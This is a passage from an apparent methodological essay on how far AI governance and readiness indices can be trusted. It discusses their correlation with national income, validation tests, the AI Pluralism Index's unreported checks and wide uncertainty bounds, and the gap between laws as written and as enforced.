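| Stanford: R&D | 0.01 |
| OECD: innovation | 0.22 |
| Tortoise: R&D | 0.37 |
| Oxford Insights: innovation capacity | 0.59 |
| IMF: innovation and economic integration | 0.70 |
| AGILE: AI development level | 0.70 |

Half of these correlations are 0.59 or higher. None of them measures how closely a score for laws or oversight follows income. Levy Yeyati also finds that high-income countries typically score higher on the average of the three indices with the broadest coverage.

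Suppose a governance index had a correlation of 0.90 with GDP per capita. Income would then account for 81 percent (0.90²) of the variation in its scores. If the index had a reliability of 0.90, another 10 percent would be random error. Only 9 percent would be left to measure anything about a country beyond its income, and more than half of the variation in scores among equally rich countries would be random error. Anyone who wanted a rough ranking could use GDP figures instead.

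Cronbach and Meehl use similar reasoning for a test of creativity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a correlation of 0.40 with an arithmetic test means that at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant. The argument is weaker for AI governance, because governance isn't defined as independent of wealth. Rich countries can afford more regulators, and a good measure should reflect that. A correlation with GDP is not a flaw in an index of the resources a country has for adopting AI, but it becomes a problem when people read the score as a judgment of a government's decisions.

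One solution is to compare each country's score with the score expected for its economy. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* does this with the IMF's index and identifies 24 countries that score higher than expected. Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. It has privacy laws in line with international standards and an office for responsible AI.

This comparison is more informative about policy than the raw ranking, but subtracting the expected score removes much of the real variation and leaves all the random error. With the figures in the example above, a country's lead over its expected score would shrink by about half, on average, if someone measured it again independently. A lead also doesn't show that policy caused it, because foreign aid or a young population could raise a country's score. A stronger test would check whether scores rise after governments adopt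 particular policies and stay flat in similar countries that don't.

### Testing predictions about causes and effects

Two measures can be highly correlated and still lead to different answers to a research question. Adcock and Collier describe a study in which Zachary Elkins tested the well-known claim that democracies rarely fight one another, using both a yes-or-no measure of democracy and a graded one. Other researchers had found that the two types of measure were strongly associated. Elkins found strong support for the claim when he used the graded measure, but no statistically significant support when he used the yes-or-no measure. If the claim is true, the graded measure is probably better.

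Researchers can't then use the graded measure as new evidence that democracies rarely fight one another, because they assumed this when choosing the measure. AI governance also has few causal claims this well established, so if a strictness score were unrelated to AI incidents, few researchers would know whether the score or the theory was wrong.

It makes sense to start with predictions that almost nobody would dispute. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes toward the church, whose developers checked that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Likewise, a score for binding AI rules should rise when the main duties of a law take effect, and countries that require companies to register AI systems should have more registered systems than countries that don't. Passing such tests is only modest evidence that a score is valid, but failing them would be a serious problem.

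Deliberate attempts to raise a score provide another test. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index", for example by publishing glossy strategies or setting up showcase institutions. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching for intelligence tests. A higher score is still valid if coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, but the test is a poor measure if only the score improves. Researchers could follow countries whose readiness scores jumped after they published a strategy and check whether their public agencies then used AI more or better than agencies in similar countries. If only the score changed, the index was measuring whether a government had published a strategy.

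### A validation plan without published results

The AI Pluralism Index has one of the more complete validation plans in AI governance. It scores companies and other producers of AI rather than countries. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) defines pluralism as how much the people an AI system affects can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. The index's four equally weighted parts are participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability.

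The plan includes most of the tests described here. Mushkani checks the content of the categories by comparing them with established frameworks. The transparency score should correlate with outside assessments of transparency "without complete overlap", and the accountability indicators should match whether a producer has audits and a process for reporting security flaws. Two people will code a sample of the evidence for each release, and Mushkani will also test how much the ranking changes with different weights.

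The abstract presents these checks as part of the work, but the paper doesn't report any agreement between coders or any correlation with another index. It gives scores for a pilot group and the share of indicators for which the team found evidence. OpenAI has the highest score, 0.32 out of 1, with evidence on about 40 percent of the indicators. Anthropic is second with 0.20 and evidence on about 28 percent. The median share is about 18 percent.

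To show how much is missing, Mushkani recommends publishing a lower bound that counts every unknown indicator as 0 and an upper bound that counts it as 1. If the unknown indicators are spread evenly across the index's four parts, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. Because these ranges overlap, the difference between the two companies' scores can't support a claim about which is more pluralistic.

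The scoring rules are also somewhat unclear about what counts as unknown. The general rubric gives 0 when there is "no verifiable artifact", but the formulas treat missing evidence as unknown and leave it out of the main score. A coder who finds no appeals process on a company's website could enter either 0 or unknown. Double coding would probably expose this ambiguity quickly.

To make the planned correlations a more demanding test, Mushkani would need to name a range in advance, because nearly any positive figure below 1 would fit the prediction about transparency. The pilot is also too small to test that prediction well. With the 12 producers the paper names, an observed correlation of 0.60 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. If the outside assessments also rely on companies' public documents, a high correlation could come from the shared method. Asking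 users what happened when they tried to appeal a decision would be a more independent check.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly while Stalin's government was imprisoning and shooting people for their opinions. A coder who recorded both freedoms as present would code the text correctly but misrepresent conditions in the country. Researchers who study constitutions and courts therefore often record the written rule and the actual practice separately.

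Codes for AI laws have the same limit. They can show which subjects lawmakers paid attention to and what they formally committed to, but not whether anyone enforces the rules, however accurate the coding is. Suppose 20 of 50 countries require developers to test their AI systems, and most developers do so in 11 of those 20. Most developers also test in 12 of the other 30 countries, perhaps because their customers insist on it. A researcher who coded all 50 countries' laws perfectly and used the codes as a measure of practice would misclassify 21 countries (9 + 12), or 42 percent.

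Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a carefully drafted law can score high even if the authorities barely enforce it, while a document-based scoring system can underrate informal guidance that strongly affects what companies do. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, has no fines or criminal penalties for companies, but it lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. The act would score zero on a code for penalties, although the threat of public exposure may be enough to make many Japanese companies comply. Since the error varies from country to country, researchers can't correct it by lowering every score by the same amount.

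Prabhakar and colleagues leave the comparison with practice to later studies, which they suggest could use enforcement actions, compliance records, incident data and the budgets of the responsible institutions. Each of these sources needs careful interpretation. For example, a lack of fines may mean that the regulator is inactive or that companies are obeying the law, and budgets show only whether a regulator could act.

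Checking compliance directly is slower, but the results are easier to interpret. If a law requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, researchers can draw a random sample of employers and look for the audits. They also have to find out which employers use such software, because an employer without it has nothing to publish. In a sample of 300 employers, if 100 use the software and 40 of those have published an audit, the compliance rate is 40 percent. Dividing by the whole sample would give 13 percent.

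Measuring formal rules is still worthwhile. A company entering a new market needs to know what the law requires, and a legislator drafting a bill can learn from a statute that another country enforces badly. Anyone who wants to know whether strict laws change what companies do also needs a measure of the laws alone.

A score's label has to match what the score measures. Prabhakar and colleagues state clearly in their text that their framework covers what policies provide on paper and doesn't estimate enforcement or outcomes, but they call one of their five categories "Effectiveness and Feasibility". They explain that "effectiveness" refers to how well a policy is designed and prepared for implementation. Someone who sees only a chart of the five category scores, though, will probably assume that a country with a high score has effective AI policies. "Provisions for implementation" would be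 a safer name.
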